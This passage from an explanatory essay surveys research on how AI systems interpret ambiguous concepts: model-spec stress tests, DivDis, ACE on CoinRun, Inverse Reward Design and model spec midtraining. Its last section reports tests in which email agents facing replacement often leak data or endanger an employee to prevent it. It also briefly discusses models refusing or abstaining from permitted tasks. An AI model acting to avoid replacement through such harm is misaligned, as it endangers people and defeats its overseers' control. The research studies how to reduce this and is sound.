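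All the insurance questions concerned what a word covers, so they don't show whether a model would follow a rule's text or its purpose when the two conflict, as they did when volunteers judged whether a guide dog broke a restaurant's ban on dogs. Some indirect evidence comes from model specs, because developers now use language models to judge whether an answer complies with a spec.

### Three hundred thousand conflicts

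Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, searched for requests that a spec does not settle. They started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had language models write a request for each pair that set the two values against each other. In one request, a user wants a paragraph for his board promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will save 50 per cent. The researchers added versions in which the user already leaned towards one of the values.

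This produced more than 300,000 varied scenarios, and 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered each of them. To compare the answers, another model wrote a scale of possible responses for each value, from 0 for strongly opposing it to 6 for strongly favouring it. It then placed every answer on the scale. The disagreement in a scenario *x* is

D(x) = max { SD(r₁, …, r₁₂), SD(s₁, …, s₁₂) },

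where the *r* are the 12 models' scores on one value, the *s* are their scores on the other, and SD is the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. The researchers counted disagreement as high when D was at least 1.5. If six models score 6 and the other six score 3, D is exactly 1.5. One model that differs from 11 others reaches the threshold only if it is at the opposite end of the scale.

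In more than 220,000 scenarios, at least one pair of models disagreed significantly, and in more than 70,000 the answers diverged across most of the models. The researchers designed every scenario to force a conflict, so these figures don't show how often models disagree in ordinary use. Some of the disagreement may also arise because companies want their models to behave differently. A Claude model and a Grok model can give different answers even if Anthropic's and xAI's instructions are both perfectly clear.

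The comparison among five OpenAI models is more informative, since OpenAI trains them all to follow the same published spec. If the spec is clear and the five answers differ widely, at least one ought to comply. If none does, the spec may contain requirements that no answer can meet all at once. Zhang and colleagues had three models (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) judge compliance and took the majority verdict. All five answers failed in 1.1 per cent of randomly chosen scenarios, but in 5.1 per cent of those where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly. The rate was 0.7 per cent at the lowest level of disagreement and 9.7 per cent at the highest.

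When the researchers read the scenarios, they found two main faults in the principles. Some principles contradicted each other. For example, under the spec, models should assume that users have good intentions but should also avoid helping with dangerous projects, so a model that gets a request that might be legitimate research breaks one principle by answering and the other by refusing. Other principles used words that could be read in several ways. Two answers about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions both failed the requirement to take "an objective point of view", one because it stressed fairness and the other because it stressed the market. It isn't clear what an objective answer would have been.

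Only the fault in wording involves open texture. Honesty and kindness can conflict even when it is clear what each requires. The study measured both problems together, so we cannot tell from its totals how much disagreement comes from the wording.

The judges also disagreed with each other. Each pair agreed on 68 to 77 per cent of 5,000 answers. Their Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.42. The number of faults depends on the same judges, so it is uncertain too. At the highest level of disagreement, all five answers failed in 9.7 per cent of scenarios if a failure required a majority of judges, but in 49.4 per cent if it required only one.

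Some of the judges' disputes resemble the one between Hart and Fuller. A parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. Under the spec's standard of factual accuracy, o3 passed the answer because it contained no false statements, while Claude 4 Sonnet failed it because leaving out two well-established theories defeats the purpose of accuracy. But neither judge consistently followed text or purpose. When someone asked for financial information, o3 was stricter than Claude.

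Models can also agree with one another without complying with the spec. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues count this as a breach, because the spec requires models to present any point on a spectrum of opinion. But one could defend the refusal by citing the spec's accuracy requirement, so the models were consistent even though the text was unclear.

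### Comparing a model with itself

The same model often gives different answers to the same question, so two models can disagree without interpreting a word differently. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) measured variation both between models and within the same model. The study used pairs of chatbot answers in which someone had marked one answer as better. Language models proposed short principles to explain these choices, such as "Select the response that uses more specific and professional language." Six models then applied 60 of these principles to new pairs, deciding first whether each principle was relevant and then which answer it favoured.

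| | Two different models | The same model, run again |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on whether the principle applied | 82.8% | 87.0% |
| Agreed on which answer it favoured, if both said it applied | 72.2% | 80.5% |

Different models agreed with each other 72.2 per cent of the time, while a model agreed with itself only 80.5 per cent of the time. A second model with the same understanding and the same amount of randomness would also agree with the first about 80.5 per cent of the time, so only the 8.3-point gap is evidence that the models read the principles differently. For whether a principle applied, the corresponding gap is 4.2 points.

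A simple calculation shows what these figures could mean. Suppose a model leans towards one answer in every pair but departs from that leaning with probability *e* each time. Two runs agree if both follow the leaning or both depart from it, so

(1 − e)² + e² = 0.805,

which makes *e* about 0.11. If two such models lean different ways in a share *d* of the pairs, they will agree in

0.805(1 − d) + 0.195d

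of them. Setting this equal to 0.722 gives a *d* of about 0.14. On these assumptions, the two models would have really different leanings in about one pair in seven, and randomness would account for the rest of their disagreements. In reality, the randomness is probably greater in difficult pairs than in easy ones, so this is only a rough guide.

Agreement also varied widely around the average, depending on which models were compared. GPT-5.4-nano, the weakest model, agreed with each of the others 65 to 67 per cent of the time on which answer a principle favoured. DeepSeek v3.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o agreed with one another 78 to 80 per cent of the time, almost as often as the average model agreed with itself. The margins of error are wide, but much of the apparent difference in interpretation may come from weaker models applying the principles badly.

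Even when the models' verdicts on each principle are fixed, a list of principles does not determine how to combine those verdicts. Clifford and colleagues compared a language model that read the whole list with a majority vote of the principles, and the two chose the same answer only 73 per cent of the time. They conclude that a written constitution is not a complete decision rule until someone specifies what will apply it.

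Most of the principles printed in the paper concern style and content, such as bullet points and concrete examples. The results don't show how often models would agree about "harm" or "fairness". Those words are unlikely to be easier, but testing this would require the same comparison with reruns.

### When a model returns only one reading

Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) argue in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* that consistency is the wrong thing to worry about. They use "ambiguity collapse" for when a word has several legitimate interpretations and a language model returns just one, bypassing the ways people normally argue about the word's meaning. Their "ambiguity" covers both words with several meanings and words with unclear boundaries.

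Gur-Arieh and colleagues apply this to *Snell*. Most critics of Newsom doubt that ChatGPT can reliably report the ordinary meaning of "landscaping", but they doubt that the word had a single ordinary meaning to report. A judge would normally compare the possible readings and publish reasons for choosing one, which other lawyers could then challenge. ChatGPT did not do this. They call its conclusion unqualified, which is a little unfair because ChatGPT wrote "can be considered a part of landscaping", but it did not mention any reading under which the trampoline would not count.

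People and institutions settle the meanings of words all the time, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues think language models are different because huge numbers of people consult the same few systems, often treat the reply as final, and have no way to appeal it. They list nine possible harms.

| Harm | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberative closure | People stop weighing the readings for themselves | A museum chatbot tells visitors what an artwork means |
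| Pedagogical erosion | People lose skills they would have practised | A tutoring chatbot gives the green light in *The Great Gatsby* a single meaning |
| Displacement of interpretive authority | Control over a word's meaning passes to the companies that build models | A judge asks a model what a legal term means |
| Epistemic narrowing | Other readings and borderline cases disappear from view | A school district uses ChatGPT to find library books that depict "sex acts" |
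| Normative smuggling | A value judgement looks like a neutral fact | A hiring tool names the most "qualified" applicant |
| Interpretive lock-in | An early answer becomes the default | Researchers treat a model's "toxic" labels as the correct ones |
| Monoculture | Different models all settle a word in the same way | Models name the same few "prominent figures" in several languages |
| Breakdown of shared meaning | Groups talk past each other, or lose a loose phrase that had let them cooperate | Users receive different accounts of "equality" |
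| Diminished tolerance for ambiguity | People become less able to leave a question open | Users habitually hand open-ended problems to an assistant |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues illustrated the risks on this list but did not measure how common the harms are. They also accept that a model often has to pick one interpretation to be useful. Some of the risks have much weaker support than others, and the evidence for the last one consists largely of magazine articles.

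He et al. gave a panel of models the rules from Anthropic's constitution and found that the models disagreed in 85 per cent of scenarios about what would benefit humanity. They treated this as inconsistency and proposed tightening the rules and restricting how models interpret them. Gur-Arieh et al. reply that reasonable people disagree about what benefits humanity, so the models' disagreement reflects real differences between moral positions. They would be more troubled if every model gave the same answer, because that would make a contested choice look like a fact.

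In experiments by Wang and other researchers, models instructed to be "unbiased" consistently ignored differences between groups of people. Some reasonable views of fairness require taking those differences into account to avoid making inequality worse. Rerunning the models or comparing them with each other would not have exposed this problem, because they consistently made the same choice.

The argument makes both agreement and disagreement look bad, which raises the question of what a good result would be. Gur-Arieh and colleagues want the choice of reading to be visible and open to challenge, whoever makes it. That seems right for a school library or a court, but less clearly right for someone who wants a quick answer from a chatbot about whether a film is suitable for a six-year-old.

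### Error, noise or legitimate difference?

The 85 per cent figure alone does not establish that the models hold different moral positions. If five models had identical leanings and each departed from them at random 11 per cent of the time, as in the earlier calculation, at least one would dissent in 44 per cent of scenarios. The models in He's panel may have varied less randomly than this, but ruling out noise requires running each model more than once.

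To find out why models disagree about whether an electric scooter is a vehicle under Hart's park rule, researchers could first ask each model the same question 20 times to measure how much its answers vary at random. Then they could paraphrase the question, for example by putting "no" before "yes". If a verdict changes because of the new order, that is an error, since no reading of "vehicle" depends on the order of the options.

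Paraphrases can help identify unclear cases. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a content-moderation system, presented by Dave Wilner, that tests each post against several versions of the same policy. If the verdicts conflict, the system sends the post to the policy's writers. But the insurance experiment shows that models can mishandle a negative sentence even when the case is easy. The researchers studying the scooter should therefore include a bus and a bed of poppies as controls. If rewording also changes the verdict on the bus, the model has probably misunderstood the question. If it changes only the verdict on the scooter, the case itself is more likely to be unclear.

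Tests should also let models decline to choose. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models which of two values mattered more and let them answer "depends" or "equal preference". The models gave these answers between 48 and 100 per cent of the time, where an ordinary forced-choice test would have made them pick a value. Removing the undecided answers made the rest more informative. For one large Llama model, the correlation between its value rankings and its forced choices in concrete dilemmas rose from about 0.2 to 0.7.

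Letting a model abstain can also hide what it would do. When the dilemmas also included an option to abstain, some Mistral models chose it almost every time, and for many models the correlation fell to around zero or below. Mahajan and colleagues studied preferences between values, not how models apply words, but a test of "vehicle" would face the same difficulty, because an answer of "depends" about a scooter is informative only if the model does not also give that answer about a bus.

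None of these checks can separate a mistaken reading from a legitimate one, because a model can apply either consistently. To tell them apart, researchers need to ask people. If nearly everyone says that the paint in the sculptor's bathtub is not covered, a model that finds coverage has missed an unstated intention. If people disagree, the researchers should explain the facts and the rule's purpose to them, allow "can't decide" as an answer, and see whether they still disagree. Disagreement that disappears came from ignorance or careless reading, while disagreement that persists suggests that the case is undetermined. A model that reported the split would then describe ordinary usage better than one that gave the majority's answer.

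Telling whether ordinary speakers share an answer takes more responses than researchers usually collect. With 30 people per dispute, an evenly divided population can easily produce a vote of 18 to 12, which looks like a modest majority. For the trampoline, Newsom had only a lower court's "no" based on dictionaries, a "yes" from ChatGPT and his own doubts. That was far too little evidence to tell whether ordinary speakers shared an answer.

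## Can a system notice that a concept has split, and what can it do then?

Newsom knew the trampoline was a doubtful case before he consulted ChatGPT, because two parties were arguing about it in his court. A factory robot or a program that reads X-rays usually has nobody to point out doubtful cases. It would have to detect on its own that a concept it learned in training now has more than one reading, and it might have to act before anyone had chosen between those readings.

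### Features that used to move together

Armstrong's test for a split is to take features that always occurred together in the training examples and look for new cases where one appears without the others. He gave Filan the example of an AI that learns from pictures of people. Pictures of smiling people have the word "happy" written on them, all the others have the word "sad", and the AI's reward depends on which sort of picture it is. Later the AI can change the text, so it can produce a picture of a frowning person marked "happy". The expression and the text now vary separately, so the AI should treat each as a candidate for what its reward was about.

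The AI needs new pictures for this test, but nobody has to label them. It also has to ignore the many splits that don't matter to people, such as those that depend on the length of the Bitcoin blockchain.

One easy way to look for rival readings of a concept is to train several networks on the same examples and compare their answers. D'Amour and colleagues' networks, which differed only in their random seeds, often gave different answers for unusual pictures. But networks all tend to learn simple features. If they have all learned to classify by colour, they will give the same answer for a furred red egg, and the comparison won't reveal that the concept has split.

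Teney and colleagues therefore made their networks differ on purpose. They measured how much a slight change to each part of a picture would alter each network's answer, and penalised pairs of networks that were sensitive to the same changes. The penalty was the squared cosine of the angle between the two lists of sensitivities, which is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. A second penalty discouraged sensitivity to changes that rarely occur in real photographs, such as altering isolated pixels. Without it, two networks could have avoided the first penalty while giving the same answer for every real photograph. In one experiment, three networks gave the same answers to most questions about photographs but relied on different parts of the picture.

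### Training several readings at once

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, proposed DivDis, a method that compares readings by their answers instead of their sensitivities. They imagine a program that learns from pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand. It could sort all of them correctly by either animal or background. One labelled picture of a cow in the desert would show which rule people meant, but the program first has to find both rules.

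DivDis uses labelled training examples and unlabelled examples from the new situation. The unlabelled examples greatly narrow the search. In the earlier button example, 16,384 labellings fitted the training data. If a pile of new buttons contains only three of the unseen kinds, the program can treat all labellings that agree on those three as the same, which leaves 2³ = 8 possibilities.

The network has one shared body and several heads. Each head is a final layer that turns the body's numbers into an answer, so each can follow a different rule. Training minimises

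∑ L_fit(fᵢ) + λ₁ ∑ L_MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ ∑ L_reg(fᵢ),

where fᵢ is the rule that head *i* follows, the middle sum runs over pairs of different heads, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two penalties. The first term measures each head's errors on the labelled examples, so every head has to fit the training data.

The second term is the mutual information between two heads' answers on the unlabelled examples:

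L_MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) = ∑ p(a, b) log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ].

Here p(a, b) is the share of examples for which head *i* answers *a* and head *j* answers *b*. p(a) is the share for which head *i* answers *a*, whatever head *j* answers, and p(b) is the equivalent share for head *j*. The sum covers every pair of answers. The result is zero if one head's answer gives no information about the other's.

Suppose the unlabelled pictures contain equal numbers of cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. A head that uses the animal and a head that uses the background each output "cow" half the time. Both output "cow" for a quarter of the pictures, which is ½ × ½, so their mutual information is zero. If both heads use the background in the same way, they always agree, and their mutual information is one bit. It is also one bit if one head uses the background and the other always gives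 the opposite output. Lee and colleagues chose this penalty because two heads that always disagree still rely on the same feature.

A head could also avoid the penalty by classifying every unlabelled picture as "cow". The third term prevents this by keeping the proportion of each label in a head's predictions close to an expected proportion, such as the one in the training data.

After training, DivDis finds the unlabelled examples on which the heads differ most. A person labels a few of them, and DivDis keeps the head that gets the most right. Lee and colleagues also describe two alternatives. A person can label randomly chosen examples in advance, although the heads will agree on many of them. Or, without any new labels, she can look at a map of which parts of a training picture affect each head, and pick the head that relies on the animal.

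### Waterbirds and chest drains

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on data in which a misleading feature matched the label perfectly. One dataset, Waterbirds, contains pictures of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. Only 240 of the 4,795 training pictures show a bird on the wrong background, and the researchers removed those. They made similar changes to sets of celebrity photographs and sentence pairs. The task for the sentence pairs was to say whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither, and contradictions tended to contain words like "never".

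The table shows each method's percentage of correct answers on the combination of label and misleading feature it handled worst. Group DRO concentrates on the group with the most errors.

| Task (misleading feature) | Guessing | Ordinary training | Group DRO | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of bird | 50.0 | 7.0 | 47.1 | 82.4 |
| Open mouth (lipstick) | 50.0 | 57.0 | 59.3 | 85.6 |
| Attractive face (smile) | 50.0 | 41.1 | 61.3 | 68.5 |
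| Sentence pairs (negative words) | 33.3 | 22.8 | 39.8 | 71.5 |

This comparison favours DivDis, which, unlike Group DRO, had unlabelled examples of the new situation and 16 labels for choosing between two heads. Lee and colleagues also tested two methods that learned from labelled examples of the new situation, and DivDis did better with four labels than either did with 128.

Most of the gain seems to come from the penalty for sharing information. When the researchers trained two separate networks on the bird pictures without the penalty and used labels to choose between them, the worst-group score was only 36.0 per cent, presumably because both networks had learned to follow the background.

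DivDis was less impressive when the training data contained some mixed examples. On the original celebrity photographs, it scored 55.0 per cent for the worst group, compared with 81.1 per cent for JTT, a method that gives more weight to minority examples. But JTT reached that score only when engineers used group labels to adjust its settings. Without those labels, JTT scored 40.6 per cent, while DivDis still scored 55.0.

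Two medical tests are closer to how people might use such a system. Lee and colleagues trained it to recognise tumours in tissue samples from some hospitals and tested it on samples from another. It was right 90.4 per cent of the time, compared with 86.7 per cent for the best of five rival methods that also used unlabelled samples. The other test used chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung. Many already had a thin drain in the chest as treatment, so a program can learn to detect the drain. A useful program has to find the patients who have not had treatment yet. For those patients, DivDis slightly raised a standard score from 0.717 to 0.737, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

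### The wrong unlabelled pictures

*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) tests how much DivDis depends on its unlabelled data and compares it with a similar method, D-BAT. D-BAT trains one network in the ordinary way, then trains a second to fit the same labels while disagreeing with the first on as many unlabelled examples as possible.

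Each picture combined a handwritten digit with a photograph of a vehicle. In training, a zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. The researchers then varied how often the unlabelled pictures kept to this pattern. If half of them do, a rule about digits and a rule about vehicles agree half the time, which is what DivDis is designed to find. If none do, the two rules always disagree, which suits D-BAT, but DivDis penalises the pair as heavily as it would two identical heads.

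Each method did best with a different mixture of unlabelled pictures and lost up to 30 percentage points of accuracy with other mixtures. If the old pattern holds in every unlabelled picture, neither method can separate the two rules. The researchers could control the mixture because they already knew which features mattered. An engineer facing an unexpected split would not know this, so she couldn't easily tell which method suited her data.

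The choice of network also mattered. With everything else fixed, the second-best combination of architecture and pretraining scored up to 20 points lower than the best on standard tests. Benoit and colleagues could choose unlabelled data with which one type of network learned the right rule and another did no better than chance, then reverse the result with different data. The penalty rules out heads that copy each other, but many pointless rules also satisfy it. The rule a second head learns therefore depends on the network's inductive bias, as in ordinary training.

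Benoit and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from using more than two heads, so training more may not solve this problem. They also assumed that someone would always choose the best candidate afterwards, so their results concern only the search for candidates. Labelling at the second stage cannot recover the right rule if it is not among the heads.

### Two candidate goals in CoinRun

The agent that learned to run to the right in CoinRun had no way to discover that its reward might have been about the coin. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tried to provide one with ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), which they used to propose different reward functions that fit the same training experience.

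An agent first trained on levels with the coin at the far right. It then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, without receiving any reward, and saved images from the first 50 steps of each. ACE compared these images with training images that had or had not led to a reward, and produced two candidates, one corresponding to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin.

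The researchers tried two ways of using the two candidate rewards. In the first, the agent pursued their average. In the second, it could show a person one typical high-scoring image for each candidate, and the person would pick the image with the coin, giving the agent one bit of information. The agent then practised for another 100,000 steps on levels with moved coins, using the chosen candidate as its reward.

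| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Margin over the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline that always moves right | 55.50% | |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13% | 3.63 points |
| ACE, average of both candidates | 65.42% | 9.92 points |
| ACE, candidate chosen by a person | 71.70% | 16.20 points |

Armstrong and colleagues describe the last result as a more than four-fold improvement over the standard agent. This compares the margins over the baseline in the right-hand column, since 16.20 / 3.63 is about 4.5. The agent got the coin in about 21 per cent more levels than the standard agent, and still missed it in 28 per cent of them. Subtracting the baseline is reasonable because an agent that runs to the right hits many coins by accident. But the multiple is large mainly because the standard agent was barely better than the baseline.

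The comparison is also harder to interpret because the ACE agents trained further on levels like those in the test, while the standard agent did not. Some of the gain could come from practice at avoiding monsters with the coins in new places. A fairer control would have been a standard agent with the same practice and a reward for going right. One level the researchers show is better evidence of a changed goal than the score alone. The standard agent keeps jumping against the end wall with the coin behind it, while the ACE agent turns back to collect it.

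ACE is proprietary, and the paper describes the algorithm's inputs and outputs but not how it finds the candidates, so other researchers cannot repeat the experiment from the description. The experiment covered one game with one kind of change, and the paper gives a single score for each agent without showing how much scores vary between training runs. Armstrong and colleagues call success in one test environment "a good start", but they also promise a solution to goal misgeneralisation in their title, which is much more than they demonstrated.

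### Asking a person

A person's choice can improve the result. In the comparison of the two ACE agents, the chosen reward did about six points better than the average. A system may need to ask for very few labels if it picks the right case. In Lee and colleagues' test with digits and vehicles, one label was enough to identify the better head. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, also expected follow-up questions to a system's designer to be an important remedy for badly specified goals.

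The main drawbacks of asking people are the delay and the attention it requires. A self-driving car can't wait for an answer while an unfamiliar object rolls towards it, and a person who has to answer hundreds of questions may stop reading them carefully. Armstrong told Filan that asking people was only a stopgap for current systems, which are much less intelligent than the people they ask. For later systems, he suggested predicting what people would say under better conditions, though this would also require extending a concept.

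Plaut, an AI safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, has a general research plan in which a system should first detect that its situation differs from training and then act cautiously, either by asking for help or taking a safe default action. He notes that researchers have studied detection widely for tasks like image classification, but less for agents that take actions, where he thinks the greatest safety risks are.

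A language model can ask a question in plain words, but it also has to detect when one is needed. Gopher's "What's 6?" shows that a model can learn to ask questions without learning to detect when it lacks information. In experiments by Mahajan and colleagues in 2026, newer models readily answered "depends" when given that option, and some abstained from almost every dilemma, which suggests a similar difficulty. Because the experiments supplied that option, they don't show how often a model would stop and ask on its own.

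A useful test would mix requests that have one obvious meaning, such as a request to water the plants when one is plastic, with requests that people could mean in two ways. Researchers would count unnecessary clarifying questions as well as necessary ones the model failed to ask, because otherwise a model that asked about everything would get a perfect score.

### Averaging the readings

A system that cannot ask could score each plan under every reading and choose the plan with the highest average score. This worked moderately well in CoinRun because an agent can achieve both goals by collecting the coin and then continuing to the end of the level.

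A system that averages the scores from the two readings can still choose a plan that scores poorly on one of them. Suppose one plan scores 90 on the first reading and 20 on the second, and another scores 50 on both. The averages are 55 and 50, so the system chooses the first plan. Armstrong suggested adding the logarithms of the scores instead, which gives each extra point less weight than the one before. The totals are then about 7.5 and 7.8, so the system chooses the second plan.

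He thinks people often manage conflicting values in roughly this way. Most have never decided how many human lives the *Mona Lisa* is worth, and he doubts there is an answer. But most of the answers they might give would not lead to a world without art or a world without people.

No mixture works if the readings are exact opposites. Filan pointed out that if one reading assigns positive value to human happiness tomorrow and another assigns it an equal negative value, their average gives it no value. Armstrong replied that for every strange reading that reverses a value there should be an equally strange one that strengthens it, and that these would largely cancel out. When Filan asked how a system would know to give them equal weight, Armstrong answered that it would need a prior, an initial estimate of how plausible each reading is, based on simplicity and on how people's other values behave.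 Whether the average is sensible therefore depends on that prior.

### Planning for the worst reading

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a more cautious approach called Inverse Reward Design. They imagine an engineer, Alice, who builds a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She tests it on maps with dirt and grass, and never thinks about lava. If the robot treats her reward function as a complete statement of what she wants, it may drive through lava. They argue the robot should instead treat the function as evidence about what she wants, and take into account the maps she tested it on.

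In their model, a robot's reward is a weighted sum of features, such as how many squares of each terrain it crosses. The probability that Alice would write the weights w̃ if she really wanted the weights w* is

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β w* · φ̃),

where M̃ is the set of maps she tested, φ̃ is the average amount of each feature that the robot encounters on those maps when it follows w̃, and β describes how good a designer she is. In words, Alice is likely to write a reward function if it produces behaviour she would like in the places she has in mind.

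Those maps had no lava, so the lava entry in φ̃ is zero and the weight on lava doesn't affect the probability. Alice's function therefore gives the robot a good deal of information about her attitude to grass but no new information about her attitude to lava.

Averaging would discard this information. If positive and negative weights on lava are equally plausible, their average is zero, and the robot treats lava as harmless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead sampled plausible weights and chose the route that scored best under the worst of them. To illustrate the difference, suppose some unfamiliar terrain has a 5 per cent chance of being dangerous.

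| Route | Score if harmless | Score if dangerous | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across | 10 | −100 | 4.5 | −100 |
| Around the edge | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A robot that averages goes straight across, and one that plans for the worst goes round.

In the experiments, the cautious robot entered lava less often than one that took the reward literally. It also handled disagreement between two sensors that had always agreed during training. On the new maps, lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. The robot with Alice's original reward could go to the lava by mistake, while the cautious one went to a target that both sensors recognised.

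In a harder version, the robot had no lava sensor and instead saw 50 numbers for each square. The method still worked about as well when Alice's reward used those numbers directly, but it did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that knew only dirt, grass and targets. The cautious robot then had more difficulty inferring what Alice wanted and how uncertain to be about it, because it had to reason from routes planned on terrain the classifier had already sorted. The robot that took the reward literally also did worse, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target.

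Worst-case planning, unlike averaging, can lead to a different choice when the same amount is added to every score on one reading. Suppose action X scores 5 on the first reading and 1 on the second, while action Y scores 4 and 2. The worst scores are 1 for X and 2 for Y, so the robot chooses Y. Adding 10 to both scores on the second reading doesn't change which action scores higher on that reading, but the worst scores are now 5 for X and 4 for Y, so the robot chooses X. Worst-case planning therefore needs a reference point that counts as zero on every reading.

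One possible reference point is the robot's starting position, which makes it stay put when it is very uncertain. Another is its average experience in training, which makes it try to reproduce familiar conditions. The training average did best in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' comparison, perhaps because the new maps resembled the old ones, but they expected the best choice to depend on the situation. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) also lists several ways to compute a cautious policy, including taking the worst reading separately at each step.

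A robot that avoids lava because it is unfamiliar also avoids every other unfamiliar thing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold. In an environment that changes quickly, such a robot might do hardly anything useful.

### Staying away from the split

A system could also try to prevent situations that would split its concepts. *By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations* recommends an automatic penalty for any situation in which the usual connotations of a strong preference no longer apply together. It discusses an imaginary race born wanting to be slaves, and an animal in a Douglas Adams novel that wants people to eat it. Once such creatures exist, freeing them or refusing to eat them may do them no good. But one can avoid the dilemma by not creating them, and by using unconscious robots and laboratory-grown meat instead.

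A reader of the proposal gave a stronger reason for guessing low where concepts have split, which is where a system's estimates are least reliable. A system that is good at maximising will bring about whatever situation it rates most highly, so if it badly overrates a strange situation, it will produce it. Badly underrating one only makes the system miss an opportunity.

The proposal acknowledges that this builds in a bias towards the status quo. The rule would have counted against egg donation, for example. But the penalty is only a starting point that other preferences can outweigh. The proposal's example is changing ideas about sexuality, where people may decide on reflection that the new situation is fine. This flexibility depends on someone doing that reflection.

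### Missing candidates and missing cases

All these responses require the right reading to be among the system's candidates. Armstrong told Filan that finding that reading is harder than choosing it. He thinks most of the problem is solved once an AI is hesitating between making videos of happy people and making actual people happy, since a person can then simply tell it which one to pursue.

Lee and colleagues' results show that DivDis can fail to produce a good head for the feature people meant. They gave it pictures made of four smaller images, each of which predicted the label perfectly. With four heads, the best accuracy was 99.4 per cent for the easiest feature, a handwritten digit, but only 53.4 per cent for the hardest, a photograph of an object. Guessing gives 50 per cent, and a network trained specifically on the photographs reached 68.7 per cent.

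Inverse Reward Design has the same weakness. It cannot find the right reward if its prior gives no weight to that reward or to anything close to it. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) points out that the method assumes little about the possible true rewards beyond a prior and a workable way to update it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that records terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue. Probably no weighted sum of these colours would capture what Alice wants, and planning for the worst of those sums would not protect her.

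New data may also lack the case that would reveal a split. ACE could separate the coin from the end of the level because its data included levels where they were apart. A program given only family records from before egg donation could have processed millions more of them without finding anyone like Anna or Beth. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about methods that look for features whose link with the label stays the same across environments. If the environments do not vary the misleading feature, even unlimited data may fail to identify the right one. A few very different environments can therefore be more informative than many similar ones.

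### An answer that did not exist before the question

When a person picks the image with the coin, she tells the agent about an intention that the game already had but that nobody had stated. DivDis would follow the same procedure if two of its heads had learned different readings of "mother". It would detect that the heads disagree about Anna and Beth, and request a label from a person. If she answered "Beth", it would keep the head that picks the woman who carried the child, and if she answered "Anna", it would keep the other. Either way, the head it kept would score 100 per cent on that label.

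Neither score would show whether she had reported an existing meaning or made a decision on the spot. The system could ask more people, and lasting disagreement among them would suggest the case is undetermined. But DivDis would still keep whichever head matched the most labels and discard the other. A hospital that wants to trace a hereditary disease and also know who gave birth would need both heads.

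## Can stated reasons, precedents and rules of interpretation fix how a concept is extended?

Telling a system that Beth is the mother gives it a label but no reason for it. Adding that the hospital needs to know who gave birth gives the system a reason it can apply to other unusual families. Some researchers now try to give language models reasons like this before fine-tuning. Others borrow methods courts use to apply general words consistently, such as precedents and rules of interpretation.

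### Two reasons for liking cream cheese

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) starts with conversations in which an assistant states preferences among cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie. The cheeses it prefers are both affordable and associated with America, so the conversations fit a general liking for affordable things, a general liking for American things, or only a taste in cheese.

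The researchers wrote two model specs that listed the same preferences but explained them differently, one by affordability and the other by support for America. They produced a large collection of artificial documents discussing each spec. They then trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model that had so far learned only to predict text, on each collection. They call this step model spec midtraining because it comes between pretraining and fine-tuning. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese conversations.

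The two models extended the same preferences in different directions. The one trained on documents about affordability preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, while the other took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. As a control, the researchers trained models on the documents and on instruction-following, but not on the cheese conversations. These models showed the intended values less strongly in new areas, so the cheese conversations also contributed to the effect.

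The training documents gave the models the reason. The published pro-America collection for *Model Spec Midtraining* contains 6,400 documents, including invented product reviews, podcast transcripts and company reports, and 1,400 of them are about the assistant's "core nationalistic philosophy". The largest group, 1,600 documents or a quarter of the collection, deals with what makes a cheese American. One explains how to apply a test of where the cheese was produced, and another discusses a user's question about halloumi. A stated reason can settle whether a model's preferences should depend on price or country, but "American" has borderline cases of its own, which these 1,600 documents describe.

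### Agents that learn they will be replaced

Li and colleagues also tested how midtraining affects more serious behaviour. In these tests, a model works as a company's email agent and reads in the emails that the company may replace it. It can prevent this by harmful means, such as leaking company data or endangering an employee.

The researchers wrote a spec that explains why fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why a model should distrust the thought that its ends justify its means. The spec also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. They trained two Alibaba models on documents about the spec, then fine-tuned them on simple single-question exchanges. For comparison, they fine-tuned other copies without the document training, using example answers that included the reasoning behind them. The table shows how often the models took harmful actions.

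| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the added training | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning with reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Midtraining, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

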